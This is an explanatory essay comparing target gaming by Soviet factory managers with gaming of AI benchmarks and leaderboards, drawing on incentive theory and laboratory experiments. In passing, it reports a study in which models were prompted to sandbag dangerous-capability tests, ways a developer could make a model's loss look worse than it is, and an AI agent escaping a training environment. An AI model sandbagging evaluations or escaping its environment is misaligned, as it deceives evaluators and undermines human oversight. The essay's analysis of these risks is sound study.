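# Target gaming in planned economies and in AI benchmarking

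## Plans, bonuses, benchmarks and leaderboards

Target gaming means raising a measured result without a matching rise in what the measure stands for. Its longest record comes from centrally planned economies, above all the Soviet Union, where from the end of the 1920s the state set production targets for factories and farms and rewarded managers for meeting them. A newer setting is artificial intelligence (AI), where the organizations that develop models compete on published test scores and, in some countries, also work towards targets set by the state.

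In this comparison, the planner is whoever sets a target and rewards those who meet it, such as a ministry, a state agency or, by analogy, the operator of a public ranking of AI models. The AI developer corresponds to the Soviet factory director, whose results the planner counts, and the AI model corresponds to the factory's goods.

### From the Politburo to the factory

Economists call a Soviet-type system a command economy. Ericson's encyclopaedia article *Command Economy* (2007) defines it as an economy that coordinates production through directives and targets instead of a market. Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010) describes how the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set overall priorities, which planners turned into quotas for each ministry and region. Ministries and local authorities divided these quotas among factories, farms and offices. The ratio of performance to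 plan determined most managers' rewards and reputations.

Using Stalin-era archives, Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, found that Gosplan, the state planning commission nominally at the centre of the system, drew up only highly aggregated plans and resisted making more detailed ones. In the early 1930s its most comprehensive balances covered thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. A factory usually received a few output assignments when the plan period was already half over, and almost any superior could change them afterwards. Historians searching the ministries' files have found only one finalized annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Directors therefore had to fulfil a handful of output targets, often provisional, with cost and productivity targets worked out in retrospect.

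Planners had no good unit for those numbers. Ericson argues that they needed physical quantities because their first task was to match the supply of each material to demand. But most factories made many different products, and adding tractors to spare parts gives no useful total. Gregory and Harrison conclude that output was too varied to plan in anything but roubles. So industry, construction and transport mostly had quotas in roubles at fixed plan prices, while the state bought food and timber by weight or volume. The fixed prices let planners add up unlike goods, so the rouble total was a rough measure of physical quantity. Even if the government announced a steel target in tonnes, the steelworks' binding plan was in roubles.

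Each of these simplifications left out information. A target for gross output omits the cost of inputs, and a total doesn't show whether the mix of sizes and types is the one users need. The unit matters too, because a manager gains by making heavy goods if output is counted in tonnes, expensive goods if it is counted in roubles, and small, easy goods if it is counted in pieces. Ericson argues that planners needed all of these shortcuts because the full task was far too large for them, but that every shortcut left managers room to interpret orders in their own favour.

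The director also knew what the planner did not about how much the plant could make, what it held in store and how good its products were. Ickes (2007) explains in *Lecture Note on the Command System* that, formally, information moved only up, as reports on plan fulfilment, and down, as directives, and never between a factory and its customers. Harrison describes reserves of equipment, materials and even labour that directors hid in case supplies failed or the quota suddenly rose. Planners would have ordered these reserves into use if they had known about them. Ministries behaved in much the same way, often proposing modest targets to Gosplan while quietly imposing tougher ones on their own enterprises.

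Harrison, drawing on Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers, reports that missing the monthly output plan by one percentage point cost a factory director a bonus of 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. Other members of the management team shared in the gain, which gave them a reason to help the director and keep quiet. Success also led to promotion, and repeated failure could bring a reprimand or a transfer. The plan had the force of law, so lying about it was a crime.

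### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The simplest kind is an exam with some thousands of questions and an answer key, scored by the share of questions the model gets right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, also includes in its definition that the tasks represent some broader ability. This last element matters most, because people usually read the score as a sign of something like medical knowledge or programming skill, and few care whether a model can answer those particular questions.

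A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark score or, as on the website Chatbot Arena, by users' votes. Academic groups, companies and competition platforms such as Kaggle create or host benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues cite findings that a handful of elite institutions introduced the dominant datasets, and that many benchmarks come from industry. Developers also run benchmarks on their own models and publish the scores at release, much as Soviet directors reported on their own production.

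The reward for a high place on a leaderboard is not set by a schedule, as the director's bonus was. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmark scores as a marketing tool that attracts customers and investors, and in research a strong score helps to get a paper published. Developers' spending gives some idea of the stakes. By one estimate, OpenAI paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for the computing behind a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Regulators have begun to use scores too. The European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so a high score may be unwelcome because it can bring a model under stricter rules.

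Developers can influence a score through their choice of what data to train on, which variant of a model to submit, how to word the instructions that go with each question, and which results to publish. These decisions are the counterpart of the director's. A model can also exploit a flaw in a test, and so earn a misleading score, without anyone having intended it. Eriksson and colleagues recount the case of a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it was recognizing chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images. Performance fell by more than 20 percent when they removed the images with drains. A developer who knew of such a flaw and advertised the score anyway would be gaming the test.

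Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can be deliberate or result from failing to check carefully. It can also happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. In each case, the effect on the score is the same, since the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Eriksson and colleagues report a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 programming problems from the competition website Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems added later. Memorization is the natural explanation for such a sharp break. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, whose questions developers have not seen.

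### Goodhart's law and the kinds of target gaming

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1984 that a reliable statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control people's conduct. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) connect the law to the British government's failed attempt to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. The reasoning is that a measure tracks a goal because of how people behave when little depends on the measure. Attaching rewards to it changes how they behave, so the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.

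Eriksson and colleagues quote Marilyn Strathern's later, shorter version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is catchier but makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's, which described a tendency. A measure under pressure may well keep part of its value, and we need evidence to determine how much Soviet output reports or AI scores keep.

Bevan and Hood took three kinds of gaming from the Soviet record. The first is the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back today because a good result raises tomorrow's target. They quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Leaderboards have no obvious equivalent, since no operator raises the pass mark for a developer that did well last time. The closest parallel is sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately understates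 what a model can do, for instance to avoid regulation. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues summarize, Van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their scores on other tests. The experiment shows that sandbagging is feasible, but it is not evidence that any developer has done it.

The threshold effect is the tendency to do just enough to earn a reward. If hospitals must see patients within a set number of months, those with longer waits have a reason to improve, but those with shorter waits can let them lengthen up to the limit without penalty. A planner can discourage this by basing each producer's target on its own past results, but that strengthens the ratchet effect, while a single target for everyone does the reverse.

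Output distortion means shifting effort to what the planner counts at the expense of everything else. Gregory and Harrison mention an aircraft factory whose managers were reprimanded for poor-quality work in 1934 and rewarded days later for fulfilling the plan as measured in roubles. An AI developer does something similar by tuning a model for multiple-choice questions because benchmarks contain so many of them, whether or not users ask such questions.

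Two other kinds of gaming are false reporting and storming. In false reporting, a producer claims results it did not achieve. The Soviet word for this was *pripiski*, "add-ons", and in one of Harrison's cases a transport depot invented journeys for its drivers. Storming is a rush of work just before the reporting date. In Chelyabinsk, builders completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, and officials accepted blocks of flats without plaster or running water.

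The last kind, selective disclosure, means running many tests or variants and publishing only the favourable results. It requires no false statement. Suppose a model's score varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be, on average, about a point and a half above the model's true level. A developer that publishes only that run has reported a real result, but the difference could change the rankings on a closely contested leaderboard.

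Planners find it hard to tell these practices apart, or even to notice them. Bevan and Hood list four situations in which a producer may report that it has met its target. Performance may be good throughout, or it may be good where the planner measures it and unacceptably poor elsewhere. The producer may have reported accurate figures but met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, as when English clinics with a target of seeing patients within 48 hours refused to book any appointment further ahead. Or the producer may have missed the target and manipulated the data. The report looks the same in all four cases, so the planner needs other information to tell them apart.

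### Where the analogy could fail

AI developers work under at least three conditions that Soviet factories did not, and any of them might keep target gaming in check.

Unlike buyers in a command economy, AI customers can usually switch suppliers. *The Demise of the Soviet Union* (2019) lists the lack of any legal alternative to state-assigned economic relationships among the command economy's defining features. Ickes adds that the system produced a chronic sellers' market, so buyers took what they could get. Harrison notes that buyers often saw at once when a supplier had cheated, since they needed the goods for their own plans, but they might collude in the deception instead of exposing it. AI customers may find faults harder to see, because a model that is somewhat worse than its score suggests is less obvious than a missing delivery of steel. Their ability to switch is a check on gaming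 only if they judge models by their own use and not by the same leaderboard.

AI developers are also judged by many rankings, and no single operator controls them all, whereas Soviet superiors had complete control over the indicators by which they judged a subordinate. Gaming should therefore be less rewarding for developers, since a trick that raises one score may not raise another. But a developer facing fifty benchmarks can choose which ten scores to publish, which no factory director could do. The benchmarks may also be less varied than they look, since Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that most research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets.

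Finally, outsiders can repeat a benchmark test, whereas nobody could rerun a Soviet factory's month of production. In principle, anyone with access to a model and the questions can check a published score. But of 24 leading language-model benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined in 2024, only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Small differences in the wording or formatting of a question can also shift a score noticeably, so an outsider who gets a lower score without the original set-up cannot be sure that the developer did anything wrong.

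## What incentive theory predicts

Nove's wise director never overfulfils the plan by much, because a bigger bonus this year would mean a higher target next year. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists built formal models of this trade-off, mostly with Soviet enterprises in mind. The models indicate roughly how strong the temptation to hold back should be and under what conditions it should disappear.

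### What the ratchet takes from a bonus

Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice as an optimization over many periods, where each result affects later targets. In a simple version, the manager earns a bonus of b for each unit produced above the target, the planner raises the next target by a share λ of any overfulfilment, and the manager discounts future income at a rate r per year.

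One extra unit this year earns b. It also lifts next year's target by λ, which costs the manager bλ. The target is still λ(1 − λ) higher the year after, then λ(1 − λ)², and so on, because the planner keeps adjusting it towards actual output. Without discounting, these losses add up to exactly b. The manager eventually pays back the whole bonus, and the only gain is having had the money early. With discounting, the losses are worth bλ/(r + λ) today, so the extra unit is really worth

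b − bλ/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ).

With r = 0.1, λ = 0.4 and a bonus of one rouble per unit, the manager loses 40 kopecks next year, 24 the year after and about 14 in the third year. Discounted to the present, all the losses come to 80 kopecks, which leaves 20. A manager who would have worked until the next unit took a rouble's worth of effort now stops when it takes 20 kopecks' worth. To restore the original incentive, the planner would have to pay five roubles per unit.

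The result depends heavily on how much the manager values future income. A manager who values next year's rouble half as much as this year's, perhaps because a transfer is likely, has a discount rate of 1 and keeps 71 kopecks. Moving managers around should therefore weaken the ratchet, though it also gives them less reason to look after the plant.

The value of an extra unit shrinks in this formula but never becomes negative, so if extra output took no effort, the manager would still produce as much as possible. Soviet bonuses gave managers a stronger reason to hold back because they did not rise smoothly. *Plan, Siphoning, and Corruption in the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison and Kim, 2001) describes traditional schemes in which the bonus jumped sharply at 100 per cent of plan.

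Whether a jump like this leads a manager to hold back output depends on what the plant can make next year. Suppose that the target is 100, that the plant can make 110 this year but only 104 next year, and that the planner adds half of any overfulfilment to the next target. Producing 110 would raise the target to 105, which the plant couldn't meet, so the manager would lose next year's main bonus. Stopping at 108 would raise it to 104, which the plant could just meet. But if the plant could make 110 again next year, it could meet the target of 105, and the manager would lose by stopping early.

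The formal results are mixed. Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983), in *The Ratchet*, analysed the standard Soviet scheme and found that the ratchet typically, but not always, keeps output below capacity. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987), they and James Bain modelled a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. Contrary to the conventional wisdom, managers in this model understate their capacity only under certain conditions. Bain and colleagues also showed that a planner can use the ratchet to find out how fast average capacity is growing, so there can be a good reason to base targets on past results.

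This makes the ratchet effect hard to identify in real data. A target that rises after a good year may be no harder to meet if the plant has improved as well. *The Ratchet Effect*, a recent study of managers and executives, uses a dynamic model to show that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where none existed. It proposes testing instead whether good performance leads managers to think their targets have become harder.

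### The scheme that rewarded honest targets

Managers also had a reason to understate their plants' capacity before production began, because a ministry that believed them would set an easy target. In 1971 Soviet planners introduced a bonus scheme to counter this. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), reduced it to three stages. The planner proposes a tentative target and a tentative bonus fund. The enterprise then announces its own target, and the planned fund rises by β for each unit above the tentative target or falls by β for each unit below it. After production, the enterprise gains α for each unit above its announced target or loses γ for each unit below it.

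Announcing true capacity earns the largest bonus if 0 < α < β < γ. In this example, α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the tentative target is 100, and true capacity is 120. The third column below shows the bonus for each announcement as a difference from the tentative fund.

| Announced target | How the bonus arises | Bonus this year | After the effect on later targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −3 for the low target, +6 for 30 extra units | 3 | 5.4 |
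| 100 | 0 for the target, +4 for 20 extra units | 4 | 4 |
| 120 | +6 for the target, met exactly | 6 | 1.2 |
| 130 | +9 for the target, −5 for a shortfall of 10 | 4 | −3.2 |

An enterprise earns the most by announcing its output accurately. If it announces too little, it earns 0.2 instead of 0.3 on each unit above the announced figure. If it announces too much, it collects 0.3 for each unit it fails to produce but then pays back 0.5.

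Few managers know their output in advance, and Weitzman extended the result to cover uncertainty. By raising the announced target by one unit, a manager gains β − α if output turns out high enough and loses γ − β if it doesn't. The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability of meeting the target is (γ − β)/(γ − α), so the best target to announce is the one with that probability. With the rates above, it is two in three. Soviet guidelines required α to be at least 30 per cent below β and γ at least 30 per cent above it. At exactly those limits, the enterprise would announce its median forecast, which it has an even chance of meeting. Planners could make announcements more or less cautious by changing the rates, and Weitzman recommended a high γ for raw materials, where a shortfall spreads through the economy. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to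 set the rates.

All this assumes that the enterprise cares only about the current period, or that later targets don't depend on what it does now. If neither is true, the incentives no longer ensure that the enterprise tells the truth. Weitzman set this multi-period problem aside because it was "very messy".

Suppose the planner uses the same rule as before, moving the tentative target each year 0.4 of the way toward the announced one. Each unit added to the tentative target costs the enterprise β in every later year in which it persists. At a discount rate of 0.1, each extra unit announced today therefore costs 0.24 in later bonuses, while announcing honestly gains the enterprise only 0.1 per unit this year. The last column of the table includes this cost, which reverses the ranking, so the enterprise now does better the lower its announcement.

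The planner could base later targets on actual output instead. The enterprise would then have no reason to lie about what it intended to produce, but it would have a reason to produce less. An extra unit would add 0.3 to the current bonus and take 0.24 from later ones, so the enterprise would keep only a fifth of the bonus, as in the simple ratchet.

The reform addressed this problem by fixing the numbers for each year at the start of a five-year plan and leaving them unchanged. Weitzman thought this lengthened the delay between good performance and a harder target enough to make the problem much less acute, but he did not know whether planners would keep to it. They had previously altered incentive schemes to even out bonuses among enterprises. He considered the scheme clever in theory and thought judgement should wait for evidence from practice.

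Weitzman also considered dropping targets and paying a fixed rate for results. That would remove the ratchet and the reason to plead for a low target, but planners needed to know beforehand who would produce what, because one factory's output was another's input. A leaderboard, by contrast, still works if a model scores ten points more than anybody expected, so its operator can reward results without setting a target for each developer.

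### Rewarding one task among several

The models so far use a single measure of performance and assume that more of it is better. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked what happens when a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In their model, the tasks compete for the employee's time and attention. When the reward for a measured task rises, the employee gives up more reward by working on anything else, and so shifts effort away from the unmeasured tasks even if the rewards for those tasks stay the same.

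Suppose a foreman willingly works ten hours for a flat wage, five on quantity and five on quality. The value of the work is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, which is 25. The employer then adds a bonus for quantity. The foreman now works twelve hours, all on quantity, and the value falls to zero. The bonus looks like a success in the employer's records because it has increased both effort and measured output.

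Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best bonus for a measurable task may be small or zero if an important task can't be measured. Their well-known example is teachers paid by pupils' test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The conclusion is weaker if the employee would neglect the unmeasured task anyway, or if work on one task also helps the other. The second exception matters for AI because training a model to solve test problems in mathematics may make it better at mathematics in general, in which case rewarding the score does some good.

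Gaming can itself be one of the tasks a producer spends effort on. The fixed prices in Soviet plans did not cover new or "improved" products, whose prices the producer could influence. Harrison and Kim model a firm that divides its effort between making goods and hiding price rises in this way. A firm that secretly raises its prices by 10 per cent needs only about 91 per cent of the planned output to reach its rouble total. Both activities have diminishing returns, so the firm is likely to do some of each. In their model, a firm that gets extra resources, even corruptly, produces more and hides less inflation. Tight supplies, as well as bonuses, therefore push producers towards gaming.

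A planner can respond by measuring more things, but can't list everything that matters. *Incentives in Organizations*, a survey of this field, notes that contracts are necessarily incomplete, so people can often take actions the employer did not foresee. Some organizations rely on loyalty and morale to cover what contracts leave out, but a leaderboard operator can hardly rely on them with the companies it ranks.

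### Personal targets and contests for rank

On a leaderboard, a developer's reward depends on how its model compares with the others. Lazear and Rosen (1981) studied pay schemes like this, in which prizes are fixed in advance and depend on the contestants' ranks rather than the margins between them. A small improvement in performance is then worth the difference between the prizes multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. If first place is worth $10 million more than second, and scoring one point higher raises the chance of first place by five percentage points, that extra point is worth $500,000.

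This calculation has no equivalent of λ because the operator doesn't set targets for individual developers. A developer that holds back in a close race therefore loses places and gains nothing in return. Rivals raise the standard over time whether or not the developer holds back.

A large lead is an exception. If the top model is ten points ahead and scores vary by only one point from run to run, an eleventh point does almost nothing to secure its rank. Its developer can hold back a better model until a competitor catches up. This resembles the threshold effect, with the runner-up's score as the threshold.

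Contests also spread gaming, because a competitor who games can push honest rivals down the ranking. If one developer gains three points by tuning its model to the test, an honest rival with a slightly better model drops a place. Developers who would prefer not to game may do it because they expect others to. Individual targets don't create this pressure, since a Soviet factory could still earn its bonus honestly when the factory next door padded its report. Rank also rewards luck, so developers gain by publishing only their best results.

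Competition can weaken the ratchet effect even without a ranking. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports that competition in the labour market nearly eliminated the effect, both in a model and in the laboratory. AI developers can avoid it in a similar way, by choosing which leaderboards to enter.

### Hiding part of the test

If developers are unlikely to hold back on leaderboards, the larger danger is that they put their effort into whatever the benchmark covers, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem with an evaluator who runs the benchmark and a single developer.

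A finite set of tasks matters to society, and each task is weighted by its importance. The evaluator knows about only some of them. The developer also knows about some, possibly including ones the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator publishes the scoring rule and the method for choosing test tasks, the developer decides what model to build, and then the evaluator runs the test. The developer wants the highest published score, while the evaluator wants the best weighted performance over all the tasks, including those it doesn't know about.

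Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published, incomplete list of tasks can guarantee the best result for society. They do this by adding a missing task so valuable that a model built for it would be better for society than the model with the top score. Any incomplete public benchmark could therefore fail, though not all of them necessarily do. How much society loses in practice depends on how different the missing tasks are from the published ones.

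The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to draw a single task at random from its private collection after the developer has built the model. The developer's best response is to do well on average across all the tasks that might be drawn. It may even train for tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because it doesn't know which ones the evaluator knows. This works only if the developer believes the evaluator might be well informed. A developer that correctly guessed which tasks the evaluator had overlooked could safely ignore them.

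They also show that the loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true weights of the tasks. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task, and the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Since the loss can't exceed B in any case, this limit is informative only if the distance is below a quarter.

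A score based on one random task is also far too noisy for a ranking. Using k tasks in each round reduces the variance roughly in proportion to 1/k, but the developer learns something about the test from every task the evaluator reveals. In the repeated version of the game, the loss after t rounds is at most 4B·kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, this bound stops guaranteeing anything after about 17 rounds if the evaluator reveals 8 tasks per round, and after only four rounds if the evaluator reveals 32.

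The evaluator can recover by looking for gaps in the test's coverage, for instance through users' complaints, and shifting the test towards them. Truong and colleagues simulated this using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated eight underlying skills from the answers of 48 AI systems, and let the evaluator see only the tasks that involved four of those skills. When the evaluator never corrected the test, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With regular corrections, the loss rose at first and then declined. Publishing many tasks and updating rarely gave the worst results, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

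The simulation used real test data, but its developers were simulated and behaved as the theory assumes. The model also has no rival, no choice about when to release, and no way to raise a score except by becoming better at the tested tasks. It therefore leaves out contamination, selective disclosure and holding back. It adds the point that a benchmark can steer developers in a harmful direction even if nobody cheats. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit.

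### When a high measurement is costly

AI developers should have little reason to hold back on benchmarks as long as they want high scores. But some rules make high scores a burden, and developers then have incentives more like those of a Soviet director who feared a higher quota.

Legal compute thresholds are the simplest example. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models above 10^26. A threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, or to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

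A compute threshold can miss some of the most capable models, because capability can rise a long way without a matching rise in compute. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10^26 operations per training run, in many cases far less. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to train efficiently, so this is not evidence that it was trying to stay under a threshold. The disclosure also doesn't settle the models' legal status, because California's law adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original run.

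Other proposals would limit capability more directly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

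Altman and Brockman favoured perplexity as the measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Under a limit, companies would agree not to go below a set perplexity. Researchers often state the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, as "loss".

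Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's own figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a company can adjust how it trains a model to make its loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. For example, a developer might make a model spread its probabilities more evenly over the possible next words while keeping their order the same. This would raise the measured loss, and the developer could reverse the change whenever it used the model.

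Kaplan also objects that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and would reach a limit sooner, even though it scores 137 on the index and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. This is output distortion again, with effort moving to the stage of training that the limit doesn't cover. Kaplan suggested tracking several other things alongside loss, including the finished model's capability and its ability to evade monitoring.

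These are predictions about what developers would do under such limits. No limit on perplexity has been agreed yet, so developers haven't had that reason to make their models look worse. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, but Constantin reports that it did so after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has three unreleased internal models, the latest well ahead of its best public model, but it published their measurements. Neither is an observed case of a developer holding back to keep a measurement low.

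## Laboratory experiments on rising targets

Outsiders struggle to tell when a real factory is deliberately producing less than it could, because they don't know its capacity. In a laboratory, experimenters know each participant's capacity because they either assign it or measure it beforehand.

### Chinese managers as firms and planners

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) ran the experiment closest to the Soviet case, which they report in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*. They recruited Chinese students and Chinese managers who had dealt with planners in their work. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, adds that the managers came from the textile industry and describes the procedure in detail.

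One participant plays a firm and another plays a planner. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner doesn't. The firm chooses an output level, which the planner sees before setting an easy or a tough target. Planners want to give high-productivity firms the tough target, but every firm prefers the easy one.

A productive firm must therefore decide whether to give up some earnings now to look unproductive. Suppose hiding its productivity lowers its earnings by 30 points, and an easy target is worth 50 points more than a tough one. Hiding is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an easy target by more than 60 percentage points. If planners give easy targets to 90 per cent of low-output firms and half of high-output firms, the difference is only 40 percentage points, and the firm does better to produce openly. Whether a firm should hide its productivity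 thus depends on how sharply planners react to high output.

In the actual game, the players could settle into any of three stable patterns, called pooling equilibria, in which both types of firm choose the same output level (one, two or three). The planner then can't tell a firm's type from its output.

Cooper and colleagues ran 12 sessions with managers and 10 with students. Participants played 36 games and switched roles after every six, so each spent half the games as a planner. At the standard rate, the expected payoff from pooling at level two was 30 yuan, or $3.75. Some students and all the managers played for five times as much, or 150 yuan. At the time, an associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month and most of the managers earned less than 2,000. Some sessions used neutral language, and others described the game in terms of easy and tough contracts and high-productivity firms.

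At first, most firms chose the output that would have been best if the planner had already known their type. Planners set easier targets for output levels one to three than for higher levels, and over time more of the productive firms moved down to level two. But a sizeable share of them still revealed their productivity in the last 12 games. Cooper and colleagues describe the shift towards pooling as gradual and incomplete.

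The effects of pay and language, as Fréchette reports them, were uneven:

| Change | Effect on firms | Effect on planners |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the pay (students) | More hiding at first, no difference by the end | None |
| Planning language (students) | None | Fewer mistakes, but only at standard pay |
| Planning language (managers) | More hiding in later games | A larger gap between the targets for low and high output |

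Higher pay made students learn faster but didn't change how they eventually played, which is some reassurance about the small stakes in most experiments. Managers played much as the students did, but came closer to full pooling when the instructions described a situation they knew from work.

Fréchette found something similar across 13 studies that compared professionals with students. Where the two groups differed, it was often because the professionals applied habits from their jobs, whether or not these suited the game. The managers may therefore have been recalling how to deal with a planner rather than working it out during the experiment. This hardly weakens a comparison with the Soviet Union, since Soviet directors also had years to form such habits.

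### When high output has no consequences

An earlier experiment by Chaudhuri (1998) found little sign of a ratchet effect. According to Cardella and Depew's *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), one participant set an output quota and another chose how much to produce, over two periods. Most producers played naively and revealed in the first period whether their productivity was high or low.

Charness and colleagues suggested that the game was too complex, and that participants found it hard to learn because the instructions gave no context. The second suggestion fits poorly with the Chinese results, where context made almost no difference to students playing firms. Cardella and Depew offer the simpler explanation that the participants who set the quotas seldom raised them after seeing high output. On this explanation, hiding barely changed a producer's chance of an easy target, so those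 who didn't hide were right not to. Chaudhuri's result would then be weak as a counterexample, because one of the conditions for a ratchet was missing.

Cardella and Depew ensured the condition held in their experiment by announcing the penalty in advance. They also replaced the abstract choice of an output level with real work. Students at Texas Tech University stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods, at 20 cents per envelope. To measure what people could do, the experiment included a baseline group of 42 whose pay rate never changed. This group averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period, with a range from 17 to 54, and 44.7 in the second.

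Other participants learned beforehand that anyone who finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period would get only 10 cents per envelope in the second. About three-quarters of the baseline group had passed that number. An average worker who went at full speed throughout would earn $11.39 under this rule. The same worker would earn $14.74 by stopping at 29 in the first period and going at full speed in the second, provided the early rest didn't slow them down.

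Cardella and Depew found strong evidence that participants restricted their output. Those who did were less productive in the second period, probably for lack of practice. A ratcheting target can thus lower a producer's capacity as well as its current output.

The effect almost vanished when the pay cut depended on the whole group. In this version, all seven workers in a session lost half their pay rate if at least four of them passed 29. One worker's restraint would usually make no difference, so most people worked at full speed and left the restraint to others. But the effect returned when Cardella and Depew let the group talk in private for three minutes beforehand.

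By the same logic, factories should hold back less if a planner bases their targets on the industry average rather than on each factory's own record, as long as the factories can't coordinate. Likewise, each AI developer would have little reason to hold back if a regulator tightened a common rule as models in general improved.

### What rivals change

Charness and colleagues tested their model of labour-market competition in an experiment where a worker of high or low ability chose high or low output in the first period. As Cardella and Depew explain, the firm then in effect chose a high or low rental fee for the second period, somewhat like a taxi owner setting the price of a car for a driver. Without competition, a substantial number of high-ability workers chose low output to avoid the higher fee. When Charness and colleagues introduced competition among firms and among workers, the ratchet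 effect nearly disappeared.

Competition between owners and competition between drivers both remove a good driver's reason to work slowly, but in different ways. Suppose a good driver can earn 100 a day, and the owner charges 40 to drivers who seem ordinary and 70 to those who are plainly good. A good driver who can rent only from this owner pays 30 a day less by seeming ordinary. If a second owner offers good drivers a car for 45, the first can no longer charge them 70, so a driver has little to lose by working hard. If instead several good drivers want the only car, they will bid the fee up towards 100, and a driver can no longer keep a cheap rental by working slowly.

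Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, state more generally that a ratchet effect can arise only if both sides gain something from staying together that they couldn't get elsewhere. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, apply this reasoning to socialist economies. In their model, the ratchet arises because the state is the only employer of managers. A large enough private sector gives managers other possible employers, which makes the state's promises about future incentives more credible.

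Evidence from real markets is more limited. Allen and Lueck (1999) found no ratchet in contracts between American landowners and tenant farmers, and Bojilov and colleagues think strong competition could be the reason. Cardella and Depew are less sure, because the data may not have varied enough to reveal one.

Among the factors these experiments varied, competition matters most for AI leaderboards because it is the biggest difference between a leaderboard and a ministry. Developers compete for customers, and leaderboards compete for developers, who can choose which ones to enter. If the laboratory results carry over, a ratchet should be rare on public leaderboards, even though it was a persistent complaint about Soviet plans.

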